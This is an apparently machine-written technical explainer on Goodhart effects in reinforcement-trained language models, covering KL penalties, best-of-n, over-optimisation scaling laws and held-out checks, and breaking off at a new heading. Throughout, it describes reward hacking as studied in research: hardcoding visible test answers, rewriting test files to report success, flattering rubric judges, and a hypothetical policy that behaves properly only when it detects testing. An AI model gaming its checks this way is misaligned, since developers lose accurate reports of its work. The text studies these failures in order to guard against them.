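# Controls against Goodhart effects in reward-trained models: KL penalties, limited optimisation and held-out checks

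## Reward training and the ways a proxy reward fails

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on scores instead of on examples to imitate. Developers of large language models use it after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, to make the model better at assisting users, doing mathematics or programming. The model produces answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training shifts the model towards the kind of answer that scores well. Researchers call the score a proxy reward because it only approximates what the developers want. If the model is optimised too strongly for the score, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse. Developers can control this in three practical ways: penalising drift from the starting model, training in limited stretches with a test before each continuation, and reserving prompts, tests and graders that are never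 used in training.

### One step of training

A language model gives every possible answer to a prompt some probability. RL researchers call the model, seen as this distribution, a policy. In each RL step, the training program samples several answers to a prompt from the policy, scores each one, and changes the model's parameters slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The next step samples from the changed policy.

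Write x for a prompt, y for an answer, R(x, y) for the reward and π_θ for the policy with parameters θ. Training tries to raise the average reward

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)], with y sampled from π_θ(· | x),

by moving θ along the average of R(x, y) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x). The gradient of the log-probability is the direction that makes y more likely, so each sampled answer pulls the policy towards itself in proportion to its reward. GRPO, a common algorithm, first subtracts the average reward of all the answers sampled for the same prompt. Suppose the policy writes eight programs and three pass their tests, for a reward of 1 each. The average is 0.375, so each passing program carries a weight of +0.625 and each failing one −0.375 (GRPO usually rescales these weights, which leaves their signs alone). Why a program passed does not enter the calculation. One that passes by a fluke gets the same +0.625 as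 a sound one.

### Where the score comes from

For chat assistants, the scorer is often a learned reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and a second neural network learns to predict which one a person would prefer, giving each answer a single score. Training the assistant on this score is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures how misleading the score can be in this setting. The reward model is trained on a limited set of comparisons and must extrapolate to everything else. *Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, gives two typical results: long, confident answers that score well without being more useful, and repetition of rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

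A developer can instead have another language model grade each answer against a written rubric, which works for tasks with no single right answer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names flattery, self-praise and padding as the usual exploits. A rubric score can be misleading because the grader credits a criterion that the answer does not meet, or because the rubric omits something that matters, such as factual precision or brevity. A stronger grader fixes only the first fault. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used frontier models as judges to compare an RL-trained model with the model it started from. The judges preferred the trained model when they had the rubric, but the same class of judges preferred the original when judging overall quality without it.

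In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs the model's code against a test suite. The scoring doesn't depend on taste, but the check is narrow because it covers only a few inputs, or only the final answer and none of the reasoning. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes all these scorers as lossy compression. Very different behaviours can get the same score, and training then treats them alike.

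### A coding model with visible and hidden tests

A model might be asked to "write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers" and shown three tests, all of which happen to use lists of odd length. The proxy reward is 1 if the function passes all three tests and 0 otherwise. The developers also have twenty hidden tests, which include even-length lists, repeated values and an empty list. The pass rate on these hidden tests is the realised check, which measures what the developers want and is never used for reward.

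*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built on this pattern. It gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with a visible test suite that checks features one at a time and a hidden suite that combines them. For a database, the visible tests try joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test needs both in one query. Every frontier agent scored close to perfect on the visible suites, but scores on the hidden suites varied widely. One "compiler" was a 2,900-line lookup table of the test inputs. The agents revised their code against the visible tests as they worked, without RL, so the study provides evidence that visible tests are a weak target, but less evidence about what training does to a policy.

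A function that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones may just have an ordinary bug, such as mishandling even-length lists. If it consists of three stored answers, one for each visible test, it is an example of reward hacking, which means earning the proxy reward through a flaw in it, without doing the task. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between the suites as hacking because the hidden tests require only what the specification did. That definition seems too broad. They also found larger gaps in weaker models, which is what incompetence would produce. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) draw the line more carefully, calling code a hack only after a second model has checked it for stored answers.

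How strongly RL reinforces a shortcut depends on how often the policy already takes it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses p for the probability that an answer passes and q for the share of passing answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the probability of a correct answer is p(1 − q). If p then rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while q rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward nearly doubles but correct answers fall from 40% to 36%. Wrong answers that pass contribute to the update in proportion to their share of all passes, so a larger share tends to reinforce itself. In the paper's small simulation, correctness improved throughout when q started at 0.1, rose and then fell when q started at 0.3, and fell throughout when q started at 0.5.

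An imperfect proxy does not always lead to hacking. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight off-the-shelf models on an arithmetic puzzle in which the model could also edit the test file. Only two learned to cheat; the others got better at the puzzle. The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 worked solutions from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. After this fine-tuning, several of them learned to cheat during RL, and one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended with a hacking rate above 96%.

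### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms that cause this collapse (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial) and note that they often occur together.

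Regressional Goodhart is selection for luck. The proxy equals the true goal plus some noise, and whoever picks the highest proxy scores picks high noise along with high quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to choosing basketball players by height alone. In the coding example, some functions pass because the three visible lists happened to suit them, so a batch of passing functions is better than average but not as good as its perfect score suggests. Gao and colleagues put this into a formula. For a true quality X and independent noise Z, both normally distributed, the expected quality at an observed proxy score s is

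E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

When quality and noise have equal variances, half of any gain in the proxy is a real gain in quality. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this loss as unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is also mild, because in the formula quality always rises with the proxy, so this kind of noise can reduce the gains but cannot by itself make quality fall.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation of the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large discrepancies between measure and goal occur. Harm is more likely when the distribution of these discrepancies has a long tail.

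In extremal Goodhart, optimisation takes the system into a region where the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Among programs written by people or an untrained policy, an extra branch for a special case is usually a sign of care, and such programs do well on both sets of tests. With further optimisation, the policy reaches programs that consist only of special cases, one for each visible test, and extra branches no longer indicate quality. Gao and colleagues apply the same analysis to answer length, which a reward model can learn to treat as a sign of quality from data that contains no absurdly long answers. They expect extremal Goodhart to be the main reason that true quality rose and then fell in their experiments.

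Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes a proxy without changing the goal it correlates with. For example, visible and hidden test results are correlated because a correct function passes both, but a model can change the visible result alone. The simplest way is to rewrite the test file so that it always reports success. Khalifa and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did almost exactly this in nearly every hack, while the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach.

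The adversarial kind needs a second party that has its own goals and responds to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant's best-known example is the cobra bounty in colonial India, where a reward for dead snakes supposedly led people to breed cobras. A coding policy would fit if it had come to pursue test success as an end and had worked out what its graders look at. It might, for instance, write code that behaves properly only when it detects the testing environment. Hidden tests that run in the same environment would also miss that. The distinction between adversarial and causal cases is not always clear. For Manheim and Garrabrant, a teacher who alters grades is a causal case if the teacher sets the goal, and an adversarial case if the teacher is working under someone else's goal. By that rule, a policy that edits its tests is a causal case if one sees it as part of the developer's own optimising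 machinery, and an adversarial case if one sees it as an agent.

In 2022 Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to use adversarial strategies, and warned against extrapolating their results to stronger models. Wang and colleagues now list manipulating judges and rewriting tests among the known forms of reward hacking. Khalifa and colleagues are right that none of this requires a hidden agenda, since a loophole and enough optimisation are sufficient.

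### Over-optimisation and overfitting

Over-optimisation occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls. It is easy to confuse with overfitting, but the standard test for overfitting does not detect over-optimisation.

An overfitted model has memorised its training examples. In the coding case, it would reproduce solutions to the problems it trained on and do badly on new ones, and developers would discover this by giving it new problems and running their visible tests. An over-optimised model may instead have learned a general skill, such as reading whatever visible tests come with a problem and storing their answers. Because that skill also works on new problems, the visible pass rate holds up or rises on them, and developers can detect the failure only with the hidden tests. Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture on the same material, says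 that proxy scores improve even on the validation set, and describes the problem as one of measurement, not generalisation.

The terms overlap. Gao and colleagues treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample, and three visible tests are a finite sample of the inputs a median function might receive. Detection depends on whether the developers have changed the measure or only the prompts.

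*Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares scores from the judge that supplied the reward with scores from a stronger judge from another model family. Every 20 training steps, both judges graded the policy's responses to a set of prompts unlike the training prompts. The training judge's scores kept improving, while the stronger judge's scores rose, peaked and then declined. A constant bias in a judge would shift its scores up or down without changing their trend, so the decline suggests that the policy was increasingly producing responses that the training judge misgraded. The stronger judge is also a model and could make errors, but those errors would have to change as training progressed to produce this pattern.

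Moya and colleagues deliberately produced a much larger gap. Their model had to replace a sequence of digits according to rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits, and the researchers had seeded the starting model with wrong answers that would pass. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The experiment used a half-billion-parameter model and a deliberately poor verifier, so it gives little evidence of how often such a collapse happens in practice, but it shows that a collapsed model can still score well on unseen prompts.

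The same paper proves that more data from the same verifier would not help detect wrong answers that it accepts. The proof compares two worlds with the same prompts and verifier. Every accepted answer is correct in the first world, but some are wrong in the second. The verifier returns the same labels in both, so the samples, rewards and gradients follow the same distribution, and an alarm based only on that record must go off equally often in either world. The result assumes that there is no other information about correctness, such as a programmer's review of the accepted code or the results of a hidden test.

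The three controls address different parts of the problem. A KL penalty reduces the reward as the policy's answer probabilities move away from those of the reference policy, usually the model at the start of RL. This keeps the policy near the kinds of answers for which the proxy was still a fair guide, so it mainly addresses extremal Goodhart. Training in short blocks limits the amount of optimisation in any direction, so a shortcut has less time to displace correct work before someone checks the model. Held-out checks measure performance independently of the reward, and without them a developer cannot know whether the penalty was strong enough or the blocks short enough.

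## How true quality changes as optimisation continues

How strong a penalty must be, or how short a training block must be, depends on when true quality peaks. Gao and colleagues were the first to carefully measure that point, and most later work either uses or tests their formulas.

### A gold reward in place of people

Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of a training run, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, as the gold reward, the stand-in for true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation.

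They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both scores. Most runs used a policy of 1.2 billion parameters, and a few used one of 6 billion. They optimised either with RL, almost always without a KL penalty, or with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means stronger optimisation. Best-of-n changes no parameters, but the answers it keeps follow a different distribution from those the policy writes, so it amounts to a new policy.

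The gold score measures how far a proxy departs from the model that labelled its data, but not how well that model reflects what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They also warn that reward models may resemble one another too closely for the results to carry over to real settings. If the proxy and gold models have the same error, the policy can exploit it while both scores rise, and true quality would then start to decline earlier than the gold curve indicates.

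### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy π had moved from the initial policy π_ref by the KL divergence:

KL = E[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))], with y sampled from π(· | x).

The unit is the nat. A KL of 1 nat means that the policy gives its own answers, in the geometric average, about 2.7 times the probability that the initial policy gave them. KL behaves like a squared distance, so the researchers worked with its square root, d = √KL. They set the initial policy's gold score to zero, scaled gold scores to have a standard deviation of 1, and found that two formulas fitted the gold score R:

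- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- RL: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β take different values for each method and each proxy. Roughly, α is the initial rate of gain and β determines how fast proxy errors reduce it. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart. They found both formulas by trying many shapes against the data, not by deriving them from theory. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its prediction held at n = 60,000. The RL formula cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

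Each curve peaks where its slope reaches zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL at the peak.

For RL the slope is α − β log d − β. It reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak lies at

d = exp(α/β − 1).

Putting this value of log d back into the formula leaves β inside the bracket, so the height of the peak is βd.

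With α = 1 and β = 0.5, chosen for easy arithmetic, the RL peak is at d = e ≈ 2.72, a KL of 7.4 nats, where the gain is 0.5 × 2.72 = 1.36 standard deviations. Most of the improvement comes early. The gain is already 1.00 at 1 nat and 1.26 at 3 nats, so going from 3 nats to the peak more than doubles the KL for an extra 0.10. After the peak, the gain falls slowly, to 1.12 at 20 nats and zero at 54.6 nats, where log d = 2. In this example, a developer who stops somewhat before the peak loses very little of the gain.

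The position of the peak is much harder to estimate than its height because the position depends exponentially on α/β. A 10% error in β, such as using 0.45 instead of 0.5, would move the apparent best stopping point from 7.4 nats to 11.5, an increase of more than half. The formula is therefore better for describing a finished run than for setting a limit on a new one.

### Reward model, data and policy size

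Larger proxies could be optimised further before true quality fell. In RL, Gao and colleagues could use one value of α for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so true quality peaked later and at a higher level. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count.

More comparison data also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices, and optimising against them gained little. Larger proxies did not need much less data to reach this threshold, although Gao and colleagues mention that other internal results at OpenAI contradicted this. Training on the same data four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score, whereas using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

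Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but it peaked at almost the same KL as the smaller policy, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The evidence is limited because it compares only two sizes, and newer experiments complicate the result.

### Why KL does not compare optimisers

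For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues calculated the KL from n alone. Rank every possible answer by proxy score and let u be its percentile, from 0 to 1. The original policy's answers are spread evenly over u, while the best of n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The log-ratio of the two is log n + (n − 1) log u, and the average of log u under the best-of-n density is −1/n. So

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

That gives 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

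The calculation assumes that the n samples are all different. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the true KL. In their simplest counterexample, a model has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most return the better answer every time, so the true KL never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1, which is usually true for long free-form answers but not for yes-or-no answers.

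In Gao and colleagues' experiments, RL needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain in gold reward. Beirami and colleagues' correction lowers the KL figure for best-of-n, so it can only widen that difference. Best-of-n searches close to the original policy, and its KL grows with log n. Each RL step starts from the policy produced by the previous step, and without a penalty the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

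Part of that movement may have nothing to do with the reward. A policy that changes its habitual greeting adds to its KL without changing either score. A small, well-aimed change can also matter a great deal, which is more worrying. Suppose an exploit makes up 1% of a model's answers and training raises it to 50%, leaving the relative odds of all other answers unchanged. The KL is 1.6 nats, less than the formula gives for picking the best of 16. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is useful for tracking one optimisation method but not for comparing two. Their RL and best-of-n curves looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score instead of KL, although RL reached a higher gold peak.

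### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on pairs of answers. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, it minimises

−log σ(λ log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − λ log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)]),

where σ is the logistic function and a larger λ holds the policy closer to the reference. The policy's own log-ratios play the part of the reward. One might hope that with no proxy model to exploit there would be no over-optimisation.

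Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimisation also occurs in direct alignment algorithms such as DPO. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They ran each method at seven values of λ, the strength of the KL constraint, and used GPT-4 to compare the resulting summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as KL grew. In the runs with the loosest constraint, the best model often appeared only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data.

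Gao and colleagues' RL formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a hump-shaped curve but do little to determine its exact equation.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to the finite set of pairs, which leaves most answers unconstrained. Their smallest example has three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the reverse. The DPO loss is at its minimum when the policy splits its probability evenly between those two, but also when it puts all its probability on the third answer, which nobody has judged.

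Larger models over-optimised less here. The 1-billion-parameter models over-optimised almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. This need not contradict Gao and colleagues' finding on policy size, because in DPO the policy is also the reward model, so increasing the size of one increases the size of the other.

### Replications on current models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the synthetic design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts. For each proxy they found the n that gave the highest gold score, and the gain at that n grew roughly as √log M.

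Their theory explains why the growth is so slow. If true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation s, the gain from M comparisons and a KL of K nats is at most

s√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. The first limit comes from distance and the second from information: M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and nobody can reliably pick out a better answer than the best of those. With p = 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the second limit by only about a quarter. The formula also suggests a rule for the KL budget, which should grow with log M, so ten times the data justifies about 2.3 extra nats.

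The evidence for the exact shape is weaker than the close fit suggests. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, but log M explained 99.0%. Aouad and colleagues also worked only with an unchanged model, selecting or reweighting its answers. They ran no RL, and they leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies using language models as proxy judges. These judges read two stories and named the better one, some directly and some after writing out their reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on Reddit votes, supplied the gold ratings, which followed different curves over about 460 training steps. A 4-billion-parameter policy paired with an 8-billion-parameter judge had its highest gold rating at the last recorded step, so any peak lay beyond the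 end of the run. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of the run, the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130.

Gao and colleagues had expected that last pattern but did not find it. The two results are not directly comparable, since one is measured in steps and the other in KL, but it would be unwise to assume that a larger policy can safely train for as long as a smaller one.

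A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of story pairs also poorly predicted how well it trained a policy. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, yet the direct judges produced the higher gold peak in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. Even within one judge's training, a checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

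The same experiment gives good reason for caution about gold scores. In one of the high-scoring runs, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues used a different, much larger judge to compare the two kinds of policy, it preferred the ones trained by direct judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to chance.

### Curves that do not rise and then fall

A proxy can score every answer wrongly without doing harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant c. It ranks all answers exactly as the true reward does, so best-of-n keeps the same answer under either. In RL the constant adds c · E[∇ log π(y | x)] to the average update, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. GRPO also removes the constant from each batch by subtracting the group average. Error matters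 when it differs between answers to the same prompt, as a bonus for length does.

Best-of-n makes it easy to see which errors matter. Let q(u) be the average true quality of answers at proxy percentile u. The expected quality after picking the best of n is

f(n) = ∫ q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du, for u from 0 to 1.

Raising n shifts the weight towards u = 1. The early part of the curve depends on whether higher-scoring answers are better in general, while the late part depends only on how good the very top-scoring answers are.

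Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four shapes the curve of true quality can take: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and decline from the start. They present a theorem that, for any bounded, non-negative true reward, the curve for best-of-n changes direction at most once. This is too strong as stated. Suppose answers are correct between the 50th and 90th percentiles and above the 99.9th, and wrong everywhere else. Accuracy is then 40% at n = 1, 61% at n = 3, 5% at n = 50 and almost 100% at n = 10,000. The result holds for best-of-n if q changes direction at most once. That may be common, but a developer who has only the proxy scores cannot check it.

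For problems with right and wrong answers, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a condition for the rise and fall. Suppose the proxy scores of correct answers are normally distributed with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers with μ_w and σ_w. Accuracy first rises and later falls when correct answers score higher on average (μ_c > μ_w) but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out (σ_w > σ_c). The highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

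n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

With a gap of 1 between the means, n* is about 7 if the standard deviations differ by 0.5 and about 260 if they differ by 0.3. If correct answers have the higher mean and at least as much spread, more sampling keeps helping. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in real accuracy, rather than a synthetic gold score, for ordinary best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers.

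True quality can also stay the same while the proxy rises. Wahi describes a production system in which an automatic prompt revision copied vocabulary the judge favoured. The share of outputs whose reasoning passed the judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at finding defects did not change.

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of RL on legal reasoning, accuracy was already falling at the first measurements. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward climbed from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 0.500 to 0.333. The model was learning to avoid committing to an answer. The three checkpoints don't rule out a brief improvement before step 15, but anyone waiting for a peak in accuracy would not have seen one.

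The KL in that run was still below 0.01. Training software often logs KL per token, so the figure may not be comparable with Gao and colleagues' totals for whole answers. Even so, the result fits Wahi's argument that distance alone does not determine how vulnerable a policy is. A proxy may stay accurate far from the starting policy in some directions and be badly wrong very close to it in others.

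## How the KL penalty works

Under a KL penalty, the policy can still move far from the reference policy, but only where the extra proxy reward outweighs the penalty. The coefficient λ sets how much is subtracted from the reward for each nat of KL divergence.

### The objective and its optimum

For each prompt x, training maximises

J(π) = E[R(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y sampled from π(· | x).

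KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the KL divergence of the policy π from the reference π_ref. With λ = 0.1, a policy that moves 5 nats from the reference must gain more than 0.5 in average reward to increase the penalised objective.

The best policy for this objective has an exact formula:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R = λ log(π*/π_ref) + λ log Z. If this expression replaces R in the objective, the reference terms cancel and leave

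J(π) = λ log Z(x) − λ · KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so J is highest at π = π*. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) both give versions of this proof.

The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that depends on its reward. An answer that the reference never gives still has zero probability. Two answers with the same reward keep the same relative odds as in the reference, however small λ is, so drift that doesn't increase the reward, such as a new greeting, disappears at the optimum.

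If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the log-odds of passing rise by 1/λ, as *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* points out. A model that passes 10% of the time would pass 23% of the time at λ = 1 and 99.96% at λ = 0.1. In the coding example, a correct function and a set of stored answers both pass, so their probabilities rise by the same factor and the share of passes that are wrong stays the same as in the reference. Moya and colleagues found that a large share of wrong passes tends to grow under RL. The penalty pulls that share back towards its starting value, but at the optimum does not reduce it below that value.

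### The optimum as a Bayesian update

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(R/λ) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. Maximising J then means bringing the policy as close as possible to the posterior, which is known as variational inference. λ sets how much the evidence counts. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a weak penalty amounts to treating the evidence as almost certainly true, while a strong one produces a modest update.

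On this reading, the penalty is useful even when the reward is perfect. Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer or answers. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from reward hacking, because a model that always writes the same excellent story has collapsed without exploiting any flaw in the reward.

They also separate the choice of a target distribution from the problem of reaching it. A bad model may come from a target that gives an exploit too much weight, or from training that didn't get close to a sound target. More training can help only in the second case, because in the first it brings the policy closer to the bad target.

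The formula's weakness is that it uses the reward model's score as evidence without allowing for the chance that the score is wrong. If the reward model overrates an answer, the high score counts as strong evidence for that answer. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that reward models are exploitable proxies and that their account gives little guidance on choosing settings such as λ.

### A three-answer example

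Suppose that a prompt has three possible answers. The reference policy gives an ordinary answer with probability 0.90, a good one with probability 0.099 and an exploit with probability 0.001. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 5. At λ = 1, the numerators are 0.90, 0.099 · e ≈ 0.269 and 0.001 · e⁵ ≈ 0.148. They add up to 1.318, so the exploit gets 0.148/1.318, or about 11%. The same calculation for other values of λ gives:

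| λ | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Average proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 83.7% | 15.2% | 1.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 68.3% | 20.4% | 11.3% | 0.77 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 34.9% | 16.0% | 49.1% | 2.61 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 3.1% | 93.1% | 4.69 | 6.2 |

If only the good answer has value to users, true quality peaks at about 21%, near λ = 0.9, while the proxy reward keeps rising as λ falls.

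Halving λ from 1 to 0.5 raises the exploit's probability from 11% to 93%, because its odds against the ordinary answer contain the factor exp(5/λ), which increases by a factor of e⁵ ≈ 148. A policy that always gave the exploit would have a KL divergence of log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats from the reference and would receive a reward of 5. The penalty equals that reward when λ is 5/6.9 ≈ 0.72, and the table shows the exploit becoming dominant at about that value. A developer cannot calculate this threshold in advance, because it depends on the score and rarity of an exploit that nobody has found yet.

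Trying values of λ a factor of ten apart could therefore miss the useful range. Smaller steps are safer, and if KL jumps between two neighbouring values, someone should read the outputs before going further. A good value of λ also doesn't carry over to a new reward, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ. An exploit that scored 10 instead of 5 would take 95% of the probability even at λ = 1.

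Short tuning runs can also be misleading. At a probability of 0.001, the exploit appears on average once in 1,000 samples, or once in 125 groups of eight. Until the policy samples it, λ = 0.5 looks like the better setting, because the good answer's probability rises to 45% at a KL of only 0.4 nats.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, show how much learning can depend on how often the starting model already produces the rewarded behaviour. They rewarded models only for producing one film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned the task after a plateau of 40 steps, while one that started at about 0.5% never did. A reward with partial credit could teach even behaviour that the starting model almost never produced. An exploit's rarity in the reference model therefore gives some protection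 against it, but less if near misses also score well.

Trained policies may also stop short of the optimum. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues estimated the optimal policy for a small model by drawing many samples from the reference policy and reweighting them by exp(R/λ). After 2 million training samples, the trained policy earned clearly less reward than the optimal one at the same KL. Further training closed most of the gap.

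### Putting the penalty into the training program

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the answer is the product of the token probabilities. The log-ratio for the whole answer is therefore a sum:

log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] = Σ_t (log π(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)),

where y_<t stands for the tokens before token t. The program samples an answer from the policy, runs the reference model over the same tokens, and subtracts one set of log-probabilities from the other. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model from which RL started, but it can be an earlier RL checkpoint.

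Ziegler and colleagues put the penalty in the reward, training on R − λ log(π/π_ref). The reward falls by about 3λ for an answer that is 20 times as likely under the policy as under the reference, and rises for an answer that is less likely under the policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes the usual version for RLHF, which applies the penalty to each token using that token's log-ratio and adds the reward model's score at the end of the answer. GRPO instead puts an estimate of the KL directly in the loss, the function whose gradient is used to compute each parameter update.

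Nobody can compute the exact KL over all possible answers, so programs estimate it from samples. With r = π_ref/π for a sampled token, there are three common estimators:

- k1 = −log r
- k2 = ½(log r)²
- k3 = r − 1 − log r

The average of k1 is the true KL, but single values vary a lot and can be negative, although a KL divergence never is. k2 is biased but accurate when the two policies are close. k3 is never negative, and it has the same average as k1 because r averages 1 over the policy's samples. k3 also usually varies less than k1. In the three-answer example, its standard deviation is 1.2 nats at λ = 1, against 1.6 for k1. But at λ = 0.5 it is 2.8 against 2.3, because the ordinary answer has become rare, and each time it appears k3 gives 19.5 nats for a true KL of 6.2. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025)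 proposes an estimator based on Rao–Blackwellisation, a standard way of reducing variance by replacing a sampled quantity with its conditional average.

### A correct estimate with the wrong gradient

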